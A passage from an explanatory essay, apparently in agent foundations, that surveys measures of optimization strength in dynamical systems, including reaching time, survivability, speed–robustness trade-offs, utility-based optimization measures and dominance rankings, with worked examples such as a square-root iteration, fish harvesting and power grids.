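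All these results depend on the tolerance ε. Kittel, Heitzig and colleagues (2016) point out in *Timing of Transients* that most smooth systems take infinitely long to reach a target exactly. Allowing a tolerance makes the time finite, but the time then depends on ε and on which variables describe the state. It can also jump when ε changes slightly, because a trajectory may enter the region around the target, leave it and come back.

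The regularized reaching time is one of two proposed replacements. It is how much later one trajectory arrives than a reference trajectory, in the limit as the tolerance goes to zero. Both arrival times grow without limit as the tolerance shrinks, but under mild conditions their difference approaches a fixed value. For example, the square-root program arrives about 23 steps earlier from 1.4 than from 1, for any small tolerance. Describing the state with other variables doesn't change this difference.

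The second replacement adds up the distance from the target over the whole recovery. It still depends on the distance function, but Kittel and colleagues consider this useful because one can choose a function that represents how bad it is to be away from the target. The two replacements can give different results. In a two-variable example, they found two starting points with the same total of squared distances, although the system arrived 0.56 time units earlier from one than from the other, because it was further from the target along the way.

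### Pushes that arrive before the system recovers

Speed matters for robustness when a system is pushed more than once. With a step size of 0.01, the square-root program tolerates a single push of −1 from √2, or an endless series of such pushes if they come 30 steps apart. If they come 20 steps apart, the estimate has recovered only to 1.18 when the second push arrives and to 0.74 when the third arrives, and the third push takes it below 0. Near √2, the error falls to 37 percent of its initial value in under six steps, so one could not infer from the local speed that the program needs 30 steps between pushes.

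*Quantifying resilience to recurrent ecosystem disturbances using flow-kick dynamics* (Meyer, Hoyer-Leitzel and colleagues, 2018) compares two model fish stocks. Each settles at 100 kilotonnes and collapses if it falls below 20, so each tolerates a single harvest of up to 80. Their return times are also equal. But the second stock grows more slowly at sizes between 20 and 100, so it takes longer to replace any given harvest and tolerates fewer patterns of repeated harvesting.

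Removing 48 kilotonnes a year from the first stock can have different outcomes depending on the timing. If people take 12 kilotonnes every three months, the stock levels off between about 73 and 85. If they take 40 every ten months, it collapses. Even under the safer pattern, one extra loss of 35 kilotonnes makes the stock collapse if the harvests continue, because it can no longer recover from sizes below 54. The basin edge of 20 applies only when nobody is harvesting. A follow-up, *Continuation of fixed points and bifurcations from ODE to flow-kick disturbance models* (2023), warns that models which smooth repeated disturbances into a steady pressure may underestimate how vulnerable a system is.

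More time between pushes usually helps a system recover, but not always. Meyer and colleagues applied identical pulses of fresh water to a two-variable model of ocean circulation. With 0.1 units of time between pulses, the model temporarily left the basin of its original state, then settled back inside it. With 1 unit, it moved to the opposite circulation. After each pulse, the model's state first moves further from its target even without another disturbance, and the longer gap let it drift further before the next pulse. Meyer and colleagues note that this can't happen in continuous-time models with one variable.

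For random pushes, Schultz, Hellmann and colleagues (2017), in *Bounding the first exit from the basin*, calculate how far apart the pushes must be for each to count as a separate event. They treat a system as recovered once it is so close to the target that the next push has nearly the same distribution of results as it would from the target itself. Let ε be the largest difference they allow between those two distributions, and let β be the basin stability. The independence time is the shortest time by which the share of pushed systems that have recovered is within a small margin δ of β. If successive pushes are always further apart than this, and the system starts out recovered, the probability that it is still in its basin after n pushes is at least

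(β − δ − ε)ⁿ.

They tested this on a pendulum with slight friction and a constant driving force. Its basin stability was 0.987, and its independence time was about 60 time units for ε = 0.1 and about 100 for ε = 0.01, or three to five return times. Pushes at least 100 time units apart therefore do little more harm together than they would separately. Even so, a 0.987 chance of surviving each push leaves only about a 28 percent chance of surviving 100 pushes, and the formula with ε = 0.01 gives a lower bound of only about 10 percent. In another of their simulations, the pendulum's basin stability was 1 because each push was too small to move it out of its basin from rest, but pushes 0.1 time units apart still drove it out.

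Even when pushes come much faster than the independence time, no sequence of pushes smaller than the attractor's intensity can force the system out. Yu and Wang show that some sequence of larger random pushes can, but its likelihood depends on the distribution of the pushes. If the pushes have no maximum size, as in common models of continuous noise, the system usually escapes eventually. *Resilience of dynamical systems* describes the expected escape time as a measure for this case.

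### Staying within acceptable states

A system can return to its target quickly and still do damage on the way. In *Survivability of Deterministic Dynamical Systems* (2015), Hellmann, Schultz and colleagues proposed a measure that takes the whole path into account. Given a chosen set of acceptable states and a chosen distribution of starting states, survivability up to time t is the probability that a trajectory stays within the acceptable states from the start until t.

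Suppose another program reads the square-root program's estimate at every step and crashes if it is negative. With a step size of 0.01 and +√2 as the target, only starts between 0 and √27, which make up 72 percent of the basin, never produce a negative estimate. The other starts in the basin also reach +√2, but only after at least one negative estimate.

The linear systems with b = 0.5 and b = 12 show that return time is a poor guide to survivability. Suppose both start at distance 1 from the target in a random direction, and distances above 2 are unacceptable. The first system never moves further away, so its survivability is 1. The second goes beyond 2 from about 71 percent of starting directions, so its survivability is about 0.29. Hellmann and colleagues derived a lower bound on survivability for linear systems that depends heavily on the eigenvectors, which explains how two systems with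 identical eigenvalues can differ so much.

Hellmann and colleagues also applied survivability to a simple model of carbon in the land, sea and air. Over a range of rates at which people remove carbon from the land, the model has a single attractor, so basin stability does not change. But some trajectories pass through a state with almost no carbon on land before reaching the attractor, which the researchers assume would end human civilization. As the rate of removal rises, more trajectories pass through this state and survivability falls.

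A study of a model of the Scandinavian power grid ran 300 simulations for each of the 236 nodes, disturbing only that node and checking whether the frequency anywhere in the grid went beyond a limit. It found no significant correlation between a node's survivability and its basin stability. The limit was about 20 times as wide as in real grids, so the result concerns very large disturbances.

Estimating survivability is often less work than estimating basin stability, because a simulation can stop as soon as the trajectory leaves the acceptable states, and it doesn't require identifying the attractor first. But because survivability doesn't depend on whether the system approaches an attractor, it cannot measure optimization by itself. A rock lying still in a box has a survivability of 1 if every place in the box is acceptable, even though it never moves towards anything.

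### Time units and detours

How much faster one system converges than another can depend on the unit of time. With a step size of 0.05, the square-root program gains about nine times as many bits per step as with 0.01. If a step of size s instead counts as s units of time, as it does when the program approximates a continuous process, the larger step size gains only 1.8 times as many bits per unit of time. Steps are the better unit when the amount of computation matters, since both versions do the same work in each step.

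Speed also depends on when one measures it. Altair sketches three trajectories that all end up much higher in the ordering than they began. One rises exponentially. Another gets worse for a while and then overtakes the first, like an investor who gives up money now to have more later. The last stays low for a long time and then rises sharply, perhaps because an agent has been learning and gathering resources. The last two look weak or even harmful if judged by their early bits per unit of time.

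Altair suggests that a dip followed by a steep rise could indicate an agent, since an agent may understand the trade-off and accept worse states on purpose. The linear system with b = 12 also moves away from its target before it returns, but it gains nothing by doing so. An observer who sees only the start of a trajectory may be unable to tell a deliberate dip from ordinary reactivity.

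## Whether the quantities combine into one measure

The measures in the previous sections give conflicting results on which step size makes the square-root program a stronger optimizer. The table compares step sizes of 0.01 and 0.05, with +√2 as the only target and a tolerance of 2⁻²⁰.

| Measure | Step size 0.01 | Step size 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Basin length | 7.21 | 3.46 |
| Basin-to-target ratio | 21.9 bits | 20.8 bits |
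| Basin stability, for starts spread evenly from −5 to 5 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Smallest critical perturbation | 1.41 | 1.23 |
| Speed near the target | 0.25 bits per step | 2.3 bits per step |

The smaller step size does better in every row except speed, but counting rows is misleading because the first three all depend on the length of the basin. For example, the smaller step size's 1.06-bit lead in the ratio is just the logarithm of 7.21/3.46. If the table had a row for an adversary who pushes after every step, the larger step size would do better in that row too, since it withstands pushes of 0.22 instead of 0.044.

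Any single score has to weight speed relative to tolerance, and the program's dynamics don't determine that weight. Suppose a score adds the ratio in bits to w times the speed in bits per step. The version with the smaller step size scores higher when w is below about 0.51, and the version with the larger step size scores higher when w is above it.

Random noise raises the same problem. In *The Speed–Robustness Trade-Off for First-Order Methods with Additive Gradient Noise*, Van Scoy and Lessard (2021) studied gradient descent when every computed slope contains a random error. At first the estimate approaches the target at a steady rate, and then its distance from the target levels off. A larger step size speeds up the approach but leaves a larger error at the end. For the square-root program, if the slope's error has a standard deviation of 1, the estimate's final error has a standard deviation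 of about 0.018 with a step size of 0.01 and 0.051 with a step size of 0.05.

This ranking depends on where the noise enters. An error in the slope is multiplied by the step size before it reaches the estimate, which favours small steps. If random pushes with a standard deviation of 0.01 are added directly to the estimate, the final error is about 0.018 with the smaller step size and 0.010 with the larger, so the larger step size is both faster and less sensitive.

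The trade-off remains for more sophisticated algorithms when the noise is in the slope. Accelerated methods reuse the direction of earlier steps to converge faster. Let κ be the ratio between a function's sharpest and gentlest curvature. *Robustness of accelerated first-order algorithms for strongly convex optimization problems* (2019) shows that if an accelerated method multiplies the error by 1 − c/√κ or less at each step, for some positive constant c, it amplifies noise at least √κ times as much as gradient descent does.

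### Conflicts in other systems

Tolerance and speed can move in opposite directions until the moment a system stops working. Böttcher, Schäfer and colleagues (2023), in *Local versus global stability in dynamical systems with consecutive Hopf-Bifurcations*, give an example in which a point circles around a target at the centre of a plane. Its distance r from the target follows

dr/dt = μr − (1 + μ)r³ + 0.1r⁵.

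When μ is negative, the target attracts every start within a certain radius. This radius is also the smallest critical perturbation.

| μ | Return time | Radius of the basin |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 1.78 |
| −0.1 | 10 | 3.02 |
| −0.01 | 100 | 3.15 |

As μ rises towards 0, the area of the basin more than triples and the return time grows without limit. Böttcher and colleagues describe this as a change from a steep, narrow basin to a flat, wide one. Once μ is above 0, the centre repels nearby states and has no basin, so the basin is largest just before it disappears.

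They found the same pattern in a model of a power grid with two regions, where a control system reacts to frequency deviations after a delay. With a delay of 4.6 seconds, the normal state is stable but has a small basin. The basin is larger at 7.95 seconds, but the normal state is unstable at 8.1 seconds. It is stable again at 11 seconds, with a small basin. The largest basin they found was at a delay of about 20 seconds, on the edge of another unstable range.

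Morr and colleagues tracked their measures side by side in three models while slowly changing one parameter in each. In the model of the Atlantic current, basin stability and return time are compatible warning signs. As the freshwater parameter approaches 0.39, the strong current's basin shrinks to nothing and its return time grows without limit.

Return time and basin stability give very different warnings in Morr and colleagues' model of predators and prey. The parameter is E, the level below which the prey decline even without predators. Both species survive at steady numbers until E reaches about 0.398, after which their numbers rise and fall in a cycle. At about 0.423 the cycle disappears, and at least the predators die out. The return time grows without limit as E approaches 0.398, although both species survive beyond that point. Basin stability stays well above zero until 0.423 and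 then drops abruptly to zero, so Morr and colleagues do not consider it a reliable warning of this collapse.

Their third model, of atmospheric winds, has three attractors over part of the range they tested. They set a deadline of 20 time units for coming close to an attractor. Nearly all starting points in the chaotic attractor's basin met this deadline, but many in the other two basins did not, so the deadline changes the attractors' relative scores even though the basins stay the same. Morr and colleagues found no universal law for how the measures behave as an attractor is about to disappear.

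Return time can also be a poor guide to which of two states a system will mostly occupy. In *Balls, cups, and quasi-potentials*, Nolting and Abbott (2015) studied a plankton model with two stable states, A and B, whose return times are about 21 and 11. A's longer return time makes it appear less stable. But when they added small random disturbances, a typical simulation spent 87 percent of its time in A's basin. The disturbances kept moving the system out of the small region that a return time describes.

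### The result about utility functions

*Optimisation Measures* is the most formal attempt in agent foundations to find a single measure. Its inputs are the default distribution, a utility function that assigns a value to each outcome, and an achieved distribution, which gives each outcome's probability after an agent has acted.

An earlier attempt in *Towards Measures of Optimisation* measured each outcome's utility from the worst possible outcome, then calculated the share of the default expected utility that came from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. But adding an imaginary outcome with zero probability and an enormously negative utility could make the score arbitrarily low.

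*Optimisation Measures* therefore starts from six formal requirements:

1. Small changes in the inputs cause only small changes in the score.
2. Multiplying all utilities by the same positive number leaves the score unchanged.
3. Adding the same number to all utilities leaves the score unchanged.
4. The score is zero if expected utility is the same as by default.
5. A higher expected utility gives a higher score.
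6. The score of a gamble is the average of its possible results' scores, weighted by their probabilities.

The second and third requirements exist because utilities have no natural unit or zero point, much like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. An informal seventh requirement is that the measure be "interesting and not weird", and in particular that it provide more information than expected utility does.

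The proof shows that the first six requirements leave little room for the seventh. By the averaging requirement, the score must be an average of numbers attached to the individual outcomes. Because a higher expected utility always gives a higher score, those numbers must rank all gambles exactly as the utilities do. A standard theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern then implies that the numbers are the original utilities, multiplied by a positive factor and shifted by a constant. The fourth requirement fixes the constant, so the score is

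(achieved expected utility − default expected utility) / scale.

The scale could be the difference in utility between two chosen outcomes. It could also depend on the default distribution and the utility function in some subtler way, so the result does not completely rule out an interesting measure. *Optimisation Measures* treats the result as moderately strong evidence against such a measure.

The theorem applies to a basin and a target if states have a utility of 1 inside the target and 0 outside. Expected utility is then the probability of being in the target. If the default is that the system stays where it starts, the difference in expected utility is the system's basin stability minus the probability of starting in the target. For the square-root program with starts between −5 and 5, this difference is almost exactly 0.50 for a step size of 0.01 and 0.35 for 0.05. With a fixed scale,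 a target half as wide would get practically the same score, so the score barely reflects the basin-to-target ratio. A scale that depended on target size could restore the ratio, but someone would have to choose that scale.

The theorem does not cover the rest of the comparison table. The smallest critical perturbation depends on the shape of the basin, and speed depends on the path to the target. Two systems can have the same default distribution, achieved distribution and utilities but differ in both of these quantities. The theorem therefore does not rule out a score that combines the two.

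### Garrabrant's least disturbance

Garrabrant's measure, the smallest disturbance to the default that does at least as well on average, meets every requirement except the sixth. The size of a disturbance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new distribution q from the default p:

D = Σ q(x) log₂(q(x)/p(x)),

where the sum runs over all outcomes x. The divergence is zero if q equals p, and large if q concentrates its probability on outcomes that are rare under p. An agent gets no credit for changing the world more than its result required. If the result is worse than the default, the score is negative, and its size is the smallest disturbance that would bring expected utility back to the default level.

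*Optimisation Measures* writes the divergence with the two distributions in the opposite order. On the usual reading, that order gives an infinite score to any process that is certain to reach a target smaller than the whole space, while the order used here gives a finite one.

In the earlier example with outcomes worth 0, 9 and 10, Garrabrant's measure ranks the two processes correctly, unlike Yudkowsky's. The process that always achieves 9 scores 0.33 bits. The gamble between 10 and 0 scores −0.05 bits because its average is below the default average of 6.33.

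Under Garrabrant's measure, the score of a process cannot be an average of scores for single outcomes. If a target fills 1/1,024 of the space, a process that always hits it scores 10 bits, and one that leaves everything at the default scores 0. If a coin toss decides which of the two runs, averaging would give 5 bits, but Garrabrant's measure gives 4.0.

For a target with utility 1 inside and 0 outside, the measure has a simple formula. If a fraction h of starts end in the target, and the target's default probability is t, which is smaller than h, the score is

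h log₂(h/t) + (1 − h) log₂((1 − h)/(1 − t)).

This measure combines basin stability with the size of the target. Speed affects it only if we measure the result at a chosen time. The table gives the square-root program's scores for starting points between −5 and 5, with t about one in 5.2 million.

| Deadline | Step size 0.01: share in target | Step size 0.01: score | Step size 0.05: share in target | Step size 0.05: score |
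|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 steps | 0.01 | 0.2 bits | 0.35 | 6.8 bits |
| 100 steps | 0.47 | 9.6 bits | 0.35 | 6.8 bits |
| None | 0.50 | 10.2 bits | 0.35 | 6.8 bits |

The order changes at a deadline of just under 80 steps. Choosing the deadline sets the price of speed, as choosing w did.

### Profiles and dominance

One alternative is to report a profile, a list of separate numbers. Readers with different purposes can then draw their own conclusions, and conflicts like the one between return time and basin stability stay visible. Producing a profile need not take much extra work, because the software by Morr and colleagues estimates all their measures of tolerance and convergence time from one set of simulations.

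The main objection to a profile is that it does not answer the original question of which system optimizes more strongly. It also involves its own choice of which quantities to list. A reader who saw only the first four rows of the table at the start of this section would think the smaller step size was better in every way.

Dominance ranks one system above another only if the first does at least as well on every count and better on at least one. This requires no weights or common unit, and replacing a length with its logarithm doesn't change the ranking. The square-root program converges from starts near the root for any step size between 0 and 0.125, but dominance eliminates the upper half of that range. For example, step sizes of 0.05 and 0.075 both shrink a small error to a fifth at each step, but the larger one has a basin of length 2.94 instead of 3.46, and its smallest critical perturbation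 is 0.90 instead of 1.23. Every step size s above 0.0625 is dominated in the same way by 0.125 − s.

Similarly, each of Van Scoy and Lessard's algorithms has one adjustable number that trades speed against sensitivity to noise. At every setting, the algorithm's sensitivity is close to the lowest possible at that speed. Users still have to choose a setting, but they can ignore algorithms that are both slower and more sensitive.

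Dominance leaves many pairs unranked, including all pairs of step sizes below 0.0625. Adding a quantity can also remove an existing ranking. An adversary who pushes after every step needs pushes of 0.33 to defeat a step size of 0.075 but only 0.22 to defeat 0.05, so 0.05 no longer dominates 0.075 once the list includes this push size. If five quantities were unrelated, one of two randomly chosen systems would win on all five in only one of 16 comparisons on average. Flint's ball with a robot tolerates barriers but not memory faults, so dominance cannot rank it against the ball alone, although Flint considers the ball and robot together the stronger optimizer.

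Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, discuss the same choice for concepts such as democracy and biodiversity. They are sympathetic to the view that such comparisons always have an answer, so that for any two countries, either one is more democratic or they are equally democratic. Anyone who shares that view will think dominance captures only part of what "optimizes more strongly" means.

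### Weights and purposes

A theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya, which Hedden and Nebel restate, shows why a complete ranking is hard to get without weights. Suppose some dimensions have only an order, like grades of adversary, while others have a unit, like distance, and no common scale compares them. Suppose also that a rule ranks all systems whatever their numbers, uses only those numbers, and ranks one system above another if it is better on every dimension. If the ranking never depends on the choice of units or on arbitrarily small differences, the rule must ignore every dimension outside a single group of comparable ones.

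Hedden and Nebel argue that the theorem relies on too restrictive a view of how measurement limits the ways of combining dimensions, so they do not conclude that overall comparisons are impossible. Multiplication also gets round the theorem for some of the quantities here. If a score is the product of basin length, smallest critical perturbation and speed, changing the unit of one quantity multiplies every system's score by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. This works because the three quantities are positive, whereas the theorem also allows for negative numbers. Grades of adversary cannot be included in the product because they only put adversaries in order.

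Multiplying the three quantities together still requires choosing how much weight to give each one. The unweighted product for the square-root program is about 2.6 with a step size of 0.01 and 9.9 with a step size of 0.05, but if we take the cube root of speed before multiplying, the smaller step size scores higher.

Mitra, Kurths and Donner (2015) proposed such a product, called integral stability, in *An integrative quantifier of multistability in complex systems based on ecological resilience*. It multiplies the smallest critical perturbation by the sum over the whole basin of the local rate at which nearby trajectories converge. Dividing by a total for all the system's attractors gives a score between 0 and 1.

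In the model of the Amazon rainforest, integral stability reflects a danger that basin stability does not. Suppose the forest needs at least 60 percent cover to grow, and trees spread at a rate of 1. If their death rate rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the forest settles at 70 percent cover instead of 90. If starting cover is distributed evenly from 0 to 100 percent, basin stability remains 0.4, but the distance from the settled cover to the threshold falls from 0.3 to 0.1, and integral stability falls with it.

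Mitra and colleagues assume that the three ingredients carry equal weight, without deriving this from a purpose. Their score is better suited to comparing attractors within one system than to comparing systems. For example, the square-root program's two roots are mirror images, so each has an integral stability of one half regardless of the step size.

Fixing a purpose can supply weights that are not arbitrary. Nolting and Abbott do this for systems under small, continual random disturbances, where the purpose is to predict which state will last. They calculate how much work the disturbances must do against the system's own motion to move it from a stable state to the edge of its basin. This is based on a quantity called the quasi-potential, and one can picture it as the depth of a valley. The expected time before the system escapes grows roughly in proportion to

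e^(2 × depth / σ²),

where σ is the strength of the disturbances. In the plankton model, the depths are 0.007 for state A and 0.001 for B, which agrees with the simulation.

How local speed should count also depends on the purpose. In a system with one variable, for valleys of the same depth, a faster return near the bottom goes with a shorter expected time before escape. A score meant to predict that time therefore should not simply reward speed.

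The quasi-potential is reliable only for its intended purpose. Nolting and Abbott recommend using the approximation only when σ² is much smaller than twice the depth. In their own simulation, σ² was 0.0025 and twice B's depth was about 0.002, so the formula does not reliably predict how long the system stays in B. The quasi-potential also cannot predict the effects of large, sudden shocks. *Minimal fatal shocks in multistable complex networks* notes more generally that the right stability criterion depends on which perturbations occur.

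Böttcher and colleagues give opposite recommendations depending on the system's purpose. If its parameters are well controlled and it only has to recover eventually, they suggest running it close to the point of instability, where the basin is largest. If it has to recover quickly, as a power grid does, they recommend staying far from that point and preventing large deviations.

The strongest objection to fixing a purpose is that the score then measures how well a system suits that purpose rather than how strongly it optimizes. A power engineer can accept this, but researchers in agent foundations want to recognize strong optimizers in general, including ones whose future surroundings nobody can predict. They may therefore have no distribution of perturbations to derive weights from. *Optimisation Measures* nevertheless suggests that the search for a general measure may need clear uses to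 guide it, because without them researchers cannot tell whether a proposal is an improvement.

A commenter on that essay questioned the requirement that a better result always score higher. For someone who wants money, a menial job may pay more than robbing a person at gunpoint and getting away with it, but it is not obvious that taking the job requires more optimization. The respondent agreed that a measure could reasonably track how difficult a result is to achieve instead of how desirable it is. The respondent's case for the requirement was that people may want to credit only useful optimization.
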